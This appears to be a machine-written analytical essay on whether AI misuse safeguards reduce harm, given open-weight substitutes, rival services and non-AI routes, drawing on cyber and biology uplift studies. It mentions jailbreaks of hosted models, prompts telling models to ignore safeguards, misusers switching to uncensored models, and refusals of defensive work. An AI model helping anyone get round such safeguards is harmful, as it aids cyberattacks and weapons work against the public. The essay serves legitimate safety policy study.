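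A low price can make up for some of a model's weakness if its failures are partly bad luck, because misusers can afford more attempts, but it helps much less if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. In a real network, each failed attempt also risks alerting the owner. The simulation had no such penalty and no active defenders or defensive software, so the results probably overstate how well every model would do in a real attack. It is hard to say whether they overstate the weaker models' performance more.

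UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. It also warns against applying the findings to fields other than cyber. The findings don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large gains that two newer closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought in April 2026.

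### Kimi K3 and the best closed models

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compared a newer open-weight model with the best closed models of the day, rather than with older models it might match. The assessment appeared a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before the planned release of its weights.

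On the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

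The other test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76%, a figure reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

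Kimi K3 looks like a much better substitute on some of these results than on others. The ratio p_k / p_F is 0.6 for steps completed, 0.4 for the ExploitBench score, about 0.15 for completed network attacks and zero for running arbitrary code. A misuser who needs the whole attack to work therefore gets much less from switching than the average number of steps completed suggests. The ratio for completed attacks is very uncertain, because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

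The institutes call their results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. They tested the US models with their filters switched off, which is the right comparison for judging a safeguard because p_F describes the unguarded model.

Kimi K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on these tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, may explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of such help. If this is right, a safeguard also keeps the substitutes weaker, an effect that the formula for D leaves out.

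That is a conjecture based on an accusation, and models can also learn the skill without distillation. Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, measures the lag in general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025 it put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months. For the period from January 2026, it found an average lag of four months. Its most recent estimate for cyber ability is longer. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind as of October 2026.

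Another analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. It counts the months from when the first closed model reached a given score to when the first open-weight model did.

| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | General ability | Best available, on average | 3 |
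| UK AISI, 2025 | General ability, from external data | Best available | 4 to 8 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability | Best available, on average | 4 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 |
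| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag alone range from 3.4 to nearly seven months, so much of the spread comes from what the tests measure. In the table, open-weight models aren't always further behind in dangerous skills than in general ones. Epoch AI found a longer lag in cyber than in general ability, but CAISI found the opposite.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much closed models improved during that time. When GLM-5.2 came out, it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Fable 5, scored 60. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Using those two releases to convert the points back into months would double the lag.

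The government figures compare release dates, but after a release the lag grows by a month every month until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. A misuser blocked just before such a release faces a much larger gap than one blocked just after it.

Well-known public benchmarks tend to make the gap look too small, because developers can train for them and strong models all score close to the maximum. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of public and private benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that finding. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular public test of programming, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, they scored 42% and 61%.

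Developers' own figures deserve particular caution. Axios reports that in Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, scoring 84.5% on a benchmark called CyberGym. Epoch AI's figure, a lag of six to seven months, is less favorable. The difference may come from the choice of benchmark, or refusals may have lowered the closed models' scores if Z.ai tested them with their safeguards on.

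Benchmarks can also overstate the gap. People who run private benchmarks on open-weight models often rent them from outside hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models* warns that poor hosting can lower the scores.

The most useful lag for a risk model is one measured on a test that resembles the misuser's task. The general indices are a poor guide to attacks with many dependent steps, where the lag so far looks closer to seven months than to three.

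### Less guarded hosted models

A blocked misuser can try a rival company's hosted model instead of waiting for an equally capable open-weight model. The rival's model may be just as capable as the one that blocked him, in which case there is no lag and the only remaining obstacle is the rival's own safeguards.

The strength of safeguards varies a great deal between models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. For certain malicious requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. UK AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

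The same article describes a SaferAI evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 could be more useful to someone who wants help with such tasks than a stronger model that refuses.

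CAISI's results qualify the claim of no refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, but less often than other Chinese models. Its safeguards therefore block some misuse but let through much of the work that an attack would require.

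CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters. Z.ai and other companies that host the model can filter and monitor its use, as with a closed model. A rival's hosted service is therefore a less dependable substitute than a downloaded copy. A service with weak safeguards works for a misuser now, but the company can strengthen them later, and using the service leaves records of the misuse.

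### From a download to effective use

A misuser who downloads the weights avoids all of that monitoring but has to run the model. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Park's *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (2026). At one byte each, the parameters alone take up 750 gigabytes of memory for GLM-5.2 and 2.8 terabytes for Kimi K3, while a top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on specialised data-centre chips in the cloud. Most individuals would have to rent such chips from a company that knows who is paying.

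In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year. In the fixed-task example, a group with its own servers could have its substitute in month 5, while a person with a gaming computer might have to wait until month 12. Epoch AI's estimate concerns general benchmarks and is more than a year old.

Misusers who lack the hardware to run an open-weight model can pay a hosting company to run it for them. They are then again using a company that can keep records and close accounts, although how much hosts do this may vary.

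The other barrier that Tse and colleagues name is skill, which misusers can't rent as easily. Small details of the set-up can affect how well a model performs. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without an instruction that Z.ai recommends, and CAISI repeated some of Z.ai's own tests to check that it was running the model properly. A novice who set the model up wrongly would probably not know.

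Skill also determines what a person can do with a partial result. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of Irregular's scenarios before it failed. An experienced attacker might take over from there, but a beginner would be stuck. Tests of models working alone therefore understate p_k for skilled misusers, who are also the most likely to switch.

Altering a model can make it worse. CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 that stores its parameters at half the usual precision, apparently the same version Z.ai serves to its own users, and found no significant loss of performance in its checks. Heavier compression, needed to fit a large model on a small machine, usually reduces performance more. Retraining a model to stop it refusing may also damage its other abilities, but CAISI tested no such version, so its scores are for the model as Z.ai released it. CAISI did find that publicly known tricks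 for getting around refusals often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

Retraining can also improve a model at a particular task. OpenAI tested this by training its own gpt-oss for misuse, and a wealthy group could attempt something similar. So the standard scores are probably too high for an amateur with a compressed copy and too low for a state laboratory that can retrain the model.

The substitutes can still do harm despite these obstacles. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Many misusers lack the Epoch AI researchers' skill at getting the most from a model. But GLM-5.3, though more than six months behind, was good enough for this task, and a better closed model would have added little beyond speed or convenience.

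### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. No public test comparable to UK AISI's cyber study measures how far behind these models are in providing the help someone would need to make a biological weapon. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 is a few months behind includes biology tasks, but the published summary gives no separate figure for them. CAISI's biology test records whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

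General science tests suggest a small gap in knowledge. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 93% for Mythos Preview. Both scores are so close to the maximum that this test could hardly show a large gap. On harder science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 83%.

UK AISI found that the best models overtook biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions in early 2024 and began to write laboratory protocols that would work in late 2024. If open-weight models followed with lags similar to those measured elsewhere, they probably passed both levels by the end of 2025. A safeguard on a closed model would then protect little of that written knowledge. It could still matter for harder kinds of help, such as working out why an experiment failed, where UK AISI found the best models up to 90% better than human experts. It is not publicly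 known how far behind open-weight models are at that task.

Some of the models that misusers could switch to are specialised protein models rather than chatbots. Their developers can leave dangerous data out of training, and this safeguard remains when people download the weights. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that leaving out such data works on open-weight protein models without much harm to their legitimate uses, but that further training may undo it.

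A lag of a few months may also protect less against biological misuse than against cyberattacks. Software flaws get fixed, so an attacker who has to wait can lose the chance to exploit them. A biological project might take a year or more, and a misuser could spend the first months on work that needs no AI, then use the better open-weight model when it is released.

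## How much can misusers do without AI?

No AI developer can stop a misuser from turning to books, search engines and people who know the subject. Let p_0 be his chance of success using only these. A blocked misuser who carries on should do at least this well, because he has no reason to use a weaker AI model that helps him less than a search engine would. He will rarely do better than p_F, his chance with the unguarded model. If all blocked misusers carry on, the displacement ratio D therefore lies between p_0 / p_F and 1, whatever other AI models exist.

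Suppose misusers succeed 10% of the time with the unguarded model. If they would succeed 9% of the time without AI, D is at least 0.9, and even a perfect safeguard removes no more than a tenth of the risk, because the model adds only one percentage point to their success rate. If they would succeed only 1% of the time without AI, D could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, depending on how good the AI substitutes are.

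D can drop below this floor if a refusal discourages some people who could have managed with a textbook. Otherwise, a safeguard can remove at most the uplift that AI provides over the internet. Researchers can estimate that uplift with volunteers, which makes it easier to study than the behaviour of real misusers.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The early studies compared written plans. In a 2024 study by the research institute RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from summer 2023. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI also published a study of written tasks in 2024.

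*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study that moved the comparison into the laboratory but had too few participants for significant results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest such trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial comes close to comparing p_0 with p_F for novices.

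Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI appeared to help with individual tasks. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five. On the easiest core task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

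Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than their preregistered comparison because they chose the analysis after the trial.

### What the null result shows

The difference was not statistically significant, but AI may still have an effect. The interval ranges from AI reducing a novice's chance of success by a quarter to more than doubling it. If the true ratio is 1.4, D is at least 0.7 when everyone carries on, and a perfect safeguard removes at most 30% of the risk. If the ratio is 2.62, the safeguard could remove up to 62%. If it is 0.74, the model makes novices less likely to succeed, and the safeguard has no risk to remove.

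The trial was also much less sensitive than intended. Its designers had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the low rates Hong and colleagues observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is more informative about absolute numbers. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that AI raised the completion rate by at most about 7 percentage points, well short of the 15 that the forecasters expected. More than 90% of the novices with only the internet failed, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a misuser, didn't have to obtain the materials or join the tasks into one project. Even so, a small rise in the chance of success would matter if success meant mass deaths.

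Better models could change the result. In one task, the mid-2025 models often recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. According to the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic later said that its 2025 models had been well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that for its current models the evidence is "no longer certain". These statements concern skilled users, so they can't be used to estimate how much more a novice would achieve.

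Novices may also get better at using AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and heavy users did no better than light ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that they lacked manual skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Improving a model's written answers might not help much with those skills.

The trial's results may now apply better to open-weight models, which blocked misusers can switch to, than to the best closed models. If open-weight models lag behind closed ones by four to eight months in biology, as they do on many other tests, they reached the level of the trial's mid-2025 models by about spring 2026. In that case, a novice refused by a closed model today could get roughly the same help from an open-weight model as the trial's AI group had.

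### Larger gains on a screen

People gain far more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with only the internet answered about 5% correctly, compared with more than 17% for those who also had AI models.

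Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. The table shows what the two studies would imply for a safeguard if their ratios applied to a misuser's chance of success and everyone the safeguard blocked kept trying.

| Estimate | p_F / p_0 | Lowest possible D | Most risk a perfect safeguard could remove |
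| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues, low end | 0.74 | Above 1 | None |
| Hong and colleagues, central estimate | 1.42 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Hong and colleagues, high end | 2.62 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy | About 3.4 | 0.29 | 71% |

The last row is the least like a real attack, because answering a question correctly is only a small part of causing harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. If so, the most risk a safeguard can remove is lower for a project that depends on laboratory skill than for one that depends mainly on analysis.

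Novices did no better with AI on one of the eight sets of problems, scoring 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the novices had received the key scientific paper, so they only had to interpret it and did not have to search the literature. If so, a misuser who already knows the literature may lose less when a model refuses. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

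The models in this study had their usual safeguards, but about 90% of the people who used the models didn't indicate any difficulty getting past those safeguards. The participants were answering test questions, so this doesn't establish that the safeguards would fail against someone planning an attack. It does mean the study may understate the uplift from an unguarded model.

Open-weight models also do much better than people without AI on written knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's new open-weight model, with twelve others on several biology tests. On a test of practical virology knowledge, experts averaged 21%, while Beam scored 52% and GLM-5.2 scored 56%. If a misuser mainly lacks this kind of knowledge and a closed model refuses to help, he can still use an open-weight model, which is a much better source than a search engine. D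 would then be well above the floor that p_0 sets.

### Trials that grade attack plans

In the largest recent planning study, Gupta and colleagues from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights asked 527 participants with limited scientific training to write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used a then-unreleased Amazon model, and others wrote a plan with the search engine and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

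Gupta and colleagues found what they call material uplift only in the radiological plans, and the smallest effects in biology. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. The model may therefore have given some help in the other fields, though less.

The experts rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four fields, from 19% of the biological cases they assessed to 69% of the chemical ones. The chemical plans still showed no material uplift. Good answers from a model are therefore not enough to establish uplift, because people may already find what they need elsewhere or fail to use its answers.

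After the trial, Amazon retrained the model and strengthened its filters. In a second test, the model no longer gave material uplift over a search engine. That test did not cover what a blocked misuser could get from an open-weight model.

AI developers' own trials have mostly been much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it regarded the internet as the easiest alternative to reach, but that choice becomes harder to defend as open-weight models improve. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift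 and contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

In a small study, one person can determine the result. Reflection AI gave ten novices access to Beam and ten others access to Kimi K3, and asked them to plan a dangerous biological project in five hours. The Kimi K3 group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of that group's points. Eight people in the Kimi K3 group and nine in the Beam group scored zero.

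Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores fit that conclusion, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it can't provide a value for p_0. It mainly addresses a different question: whether Beam adds risk when Kimi K3 is already available. (Whether that is the right comparison is a matter of dispute.)

### Is the information online anyway?

People often object to AI safeguards by arguing that anyone could find the same information with a search engine. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, tested this objection as part of a benchmark of 27 models. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, describes the method. An automated system took the request the testers had given a model, ran equivalent web searches and compiled what a competent person could have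 found in a comparable time. The testers then graded how much the model's answer added to what the searches had found.

In the weapons-related categories, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond the search results. Nine of them gave accurate information that the testers considered detailed enough to act on. Only four of the 27 models were closed, so at least 11 of the 15 were open-weight. The objection is therefore wrong for at least some requests. But the result also weakens the case for relying on closed models' safeguards, because many open-weight substitutes gave answers that went beyond the search results too.

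"At least once" is a low bar. A model would count among the 15 even if it beat the search results on only one request, and the sample included two models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. But the count could also be too low, because each request was a single question with no follow-up, and a persistent user might get more out of a model.

The search system is also an imperfect stand-in for working without AI, because it automated finding and combining the information, which is part of the help a chatbot gives. An expert with an ordinary search engine might do better than the system, but an inexperienced person might do worse, in which case the test understates what AI adds for them.

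The benchmark grades text, and nobody tried to carry out an attack using that text. Hong and colleagues' trial shows how much can go wrong between getting a good answer and finishing the task. A model may also add little to simple attacks, because they don't require scarce knowledge.

The article also objects to the comparison with search engines because a model can encourage a lonely person over a long conversation, correct his mistakes and help him overcome his doubts. That could lead to more attempts even if each attempt's chance of success stays the same. Trials can't measure this effect when the organisers tell every participant to make an attempt.

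### Cyberattacks and fraud

Fraud and cybercrime differ from biological attacks because non-AI methods already work well. Criminals broke into networks and deceived people long before chatbots existed, and they can buy malicious software, stolen passwords and ready-made scams from one another. For an experienced group, p_0 may be close to p_F, in which case a safeguard would prevent almost nothing according to the formula.

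But the formula compares chances of success per attempt, and AI can also change how many attempts a criminal makes. Suppose a fraudster can write to 100 people a week by hand and deceives 2% of them. With AI he writes to 1,000 and still deceives 2%, so he has 20 victims a week instead of two. If a safeguard forced him back to writing by hand, it would prevent 90% of the harm he does with AI.

He would probably switch to another model rather than go back to writing by hand. Many open-weight models can write a persuasive message, including some small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so his D is likely to be close to 1. A safeguard on a leading closed model may therefore do little against this kind of fraud, even if AI as a whole has made the fraud much worse.

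Difficult cyberattacks depend more on skill. UK AISI's simulated network attack takes a human expert 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at an invented wage of $100 an hour. A run with an Opus model costs about $85. For a group that already has experts, AI mainly saves money and time, but it gives an amateur skills he would otherwise have to hire. The amateur's p_0 is low, so the safeguard's effect depends on how well the AI substitutes perform. They completed such attacks much less often than the best closed models.

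Even an expert may fail without AI because the work takes too long. If an attacker needs a month to exploit a software flaw by hand, the software's maker may fix the flaw first.

There is little good evidence on how large these effects are. Murray and colleagues' risk models compare attackers with and without AI, but their estimates of what AI adds come mostly from a language model playing the part of experts. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks, and that its use in scams and fraud is well documented. They also report that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-generated scams are remain limited. A trial that measured only whether each attempt succeeds would miss much of what AI changes here. Researchers would need to compare the total losses that similar criminals cause over the same period with and without AI.

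## Do blocked misusers switch?

An alternative model brings harm back only if blocked misusers use it. The formula for D therefore includes s_k, the share of blocked misusers who take each route. Measuring s_k requires observing real misusers. Model tests can't measure it, and neither can trials with volunteers, who have no plan of their own to abandon.

Good evidence would include what a blocked misuser wanted, when the developer refused or banned him, what he used next and whether it worked. One such case would prove that switching happens. To measure how often it happens, researchers would have to follow everyone a safeguard blocked over some period, including those who did nothing afterwards. A small group would be enough for a rough estimate. If 50 out of 100 representative blocked misusers switched, the true share would probably lie between 40% and 60%. Nobody appears to have published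 such a study.

### Why the evidence is scarce

Developers hold the best data on refusals and bans, but each sees only its own users. Even a single developer turns away many people. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for all kinds of rule violations, though one person may have held many accounts and most of the people banned were presumably not planning serious harm.

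Security companies look for evidence of switching on criminal forums, where people discuss AI tools quite openly. But someone who writes there that he has given up on ChatGPT may be boasting, repeating hearsay or selling the alternative. Sophos' *AI in the underground* collects advertisements for criminal tools marketed as AI-enabled, and cautions that Sophos has not validated the sellers' claims.

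Court cases give firmer facts about who did what. Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the benchmark of 27 models, also tracks real plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. It has recorded more than 30 cases involving at least 11 tools, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The organisation regards arrests and prosecutions as a lagging indicator, because they reflect what people did months or years earlier and leave out everyone who was never charged. The range of tools shows that attackers as a group don't depend on one model. These totals don't show whether any attacker chose his tool because another had refused him, or how much the AI contributed to the deaths.

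All of these sources undercount people who give up after a refusal, because those people leave little evidence. The known cases would therefore consist almost entirely of switchers even if nine in ten blocked misusers had given up. The sources also miss the most careful switchers, who have not been caught.

### What criminals write on forums

In June 2026, news coverage described criminals turning from mainstream chatbots to open-weight models. The claim comes from the security company ReliaQuest, which reports in its statement *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (2026) that forum users routinely complain about the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. One user called OpenAI's models "unusable for a long time now". Another wrote that even the smartest model was useless to him if he couldn't get past its restrictions.

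ReliaQuest concludes that criminals now prefer open-weight models without safeguards. Forum users acknowledge that these models are less capable, but value them because they behave predictably, run privately and don't stop partway through a job. If that is right, safeguards hinder misusers even when they can sometimes be bypassed, because it is hard to run a business with an unreliable tool. It would also mean that some criminals accept a lower p_k in return for reliability.

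The evidence for a shift is weak. ReliaQuest's executive summary, *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026), describes the material as incidents and dark-web discussions, but neither it nor the statement gives the number of posts or the share of users who had changed models. A shift in preference could also come from newcomers who never used a commercial chatbot, rather than from anyone switching. ReliaQuest also sells AI-based security products, so it benefits when companies worry about criminals using AI.

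A second forum study, *Threat Zone 2026* by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, does state its sample, which was more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram channels. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* reports that 22% of these posts mentioned models without safeguards. That percentage measures interest and can't be read as s_k, because many of the people posting may never have met a refusal, and someone who discusses a model may not use it.

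Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, disagrees with ReliaQuest about current use. He says in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open-weight models require considerable expertise and computing power. Both could be right if regulars on criminal forums are moving to open-weight models while most hackers, who post less or not at all, stay with the products they know. Neither side has published the usage counts needed to settle the disagreement.

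### Actors seen before and after a refusal

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement whom OpenAI happened to observe both before and after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a covert online campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped writing. About two weeks later, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

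OpenAI does not know what replaced ChatGPT in the planning. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on local machines, and Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) treats these as the likely substitute. The staff could also have written the plan themselves. According to one of the reports, 300 people in a single province worked on such operations, so p_0 was probably high for a task like this.

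OpenAI blocked the request and the campaign happened anyway, so displacement was complete if only the attempt counts. But the campaign achieved very little. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views and a meme with 108 views, the most it found for the operation on that platform. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. We can't tell whether a plan written with ChatGPT would have done better. Elsewhere in the same publication, OpenAI attributes the reach of such posts mainly to the popularity of the accounts that publish them.

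Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* provides more direct evidence, from records that misusers had carelessly left behind. These were logs of what people had typed into AI tools, along with the files they had produced. One Spanish-speaking actor wanted to break into small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The model he was using refused, and he spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before moving to a model without safeguards, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the operation took an app's database, with records of over 1,300 users.

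Here the switch led to real harm, so the substitute was evidently good enough. The refusal delayed the actor somewhat but did little else. Talos describes the two models only as censored and uncensored, so the one that refused may not have been a leading closed model.

Another actor in the same collection appears not to have switched. He had little understanding of programming and was using a model to build a tool for knocking websites offline. The model produced a basic version before it began to object. He argued with it at length, and it kept objecting. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but these fit the expectation that people with more skill switch more readily.

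Most of the misusers Talos studied did not need to switch, because they got the guarded models to comply without any sophisticated technique. The sample probably overstates how common this is. Talos found the records on machines running tools for cloud-based AI, so people who had already left for private models were less likely to be included. The sample also contains only people careless enough to leave their logs exposed.

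In other cases, actors used several models, but their reasons are unclear. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company increasingly finds this among the networks it bans. OpenAI shut down an influence operation in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude linked to the same actor. The actor seems to have moved from one guarded model to another after the ban, but may have been using both all along. The companies could make the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings in detail. A different group asked ChatGPT about automating its work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not confirm that it did so.

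### Switching for one task at a time

These cases also suggest that some blocked misusers switch for only part of their work. The Chinese user went elsewhere for the plan and returned to ChatGPT for the editing. A misuser who divides work this way needs the substitute only for tasks the guarded model refuses, and so loses less than someone who has to use the substitute for everything.

Suppose a plan has three steps that must all work. With the best model, the steps' chances of success are 80%, 80% and 50%, or 32% overall. With a weaker model, they are 60%, 60% and 30%, or about 11% overall. Someone who moves the whole plan to the weaker model keeps about a third of his original chance. If the best model refuses only the last step, he can use it for the first two and the weaker model for the third. His chance is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 19%, which is 60% of the original.

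A safeguard that recognises only openly malicious requests therefore leaves D higher than one would expect from comparing the two models. However, a misuser who divides the work still leaves part of it where the developer can see it, which is how OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi.

### Open-weight models on exposed servers

Researchers have also tried to observe the use of open-weight models directly. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to find computers exposed to the public internet that were running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days, and that about 23,000 of them produced most of the activity.

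According to Reuters, the researchers could read the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm, such as hacking, fraud or harassment. That is about 2% of all the models observed. At least 201 machines, roughly one in 900, used standardised instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this count a minimum because most prompts were hidden.

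The study shows that some people run open-weight models for purposes a commercial provider would probably refuse. It can't show how many of them came from a guarded model, or whether the prompts that could enable harm actually did. It would also miss any misuser with a private, properly secured machine.

The findings are more relevant to the cost of switching. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use other people's exposed machines for free instead of buying or renting hardware. But these machines mostly run small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth to a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2, and most of the models had been heavily compressed. SentinelLABS lists spam, phishing and disinformation as likely uses, where volume matters more than quality. The exposed machines would be little help for an attack that needs one of the strongest open-weight models.

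### How Hugging Face switched

The clearest documented switch was by Hugging Face investigators. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that they turned to GLM-5.2 when leading US models refused to help them analyse the attack of July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models.

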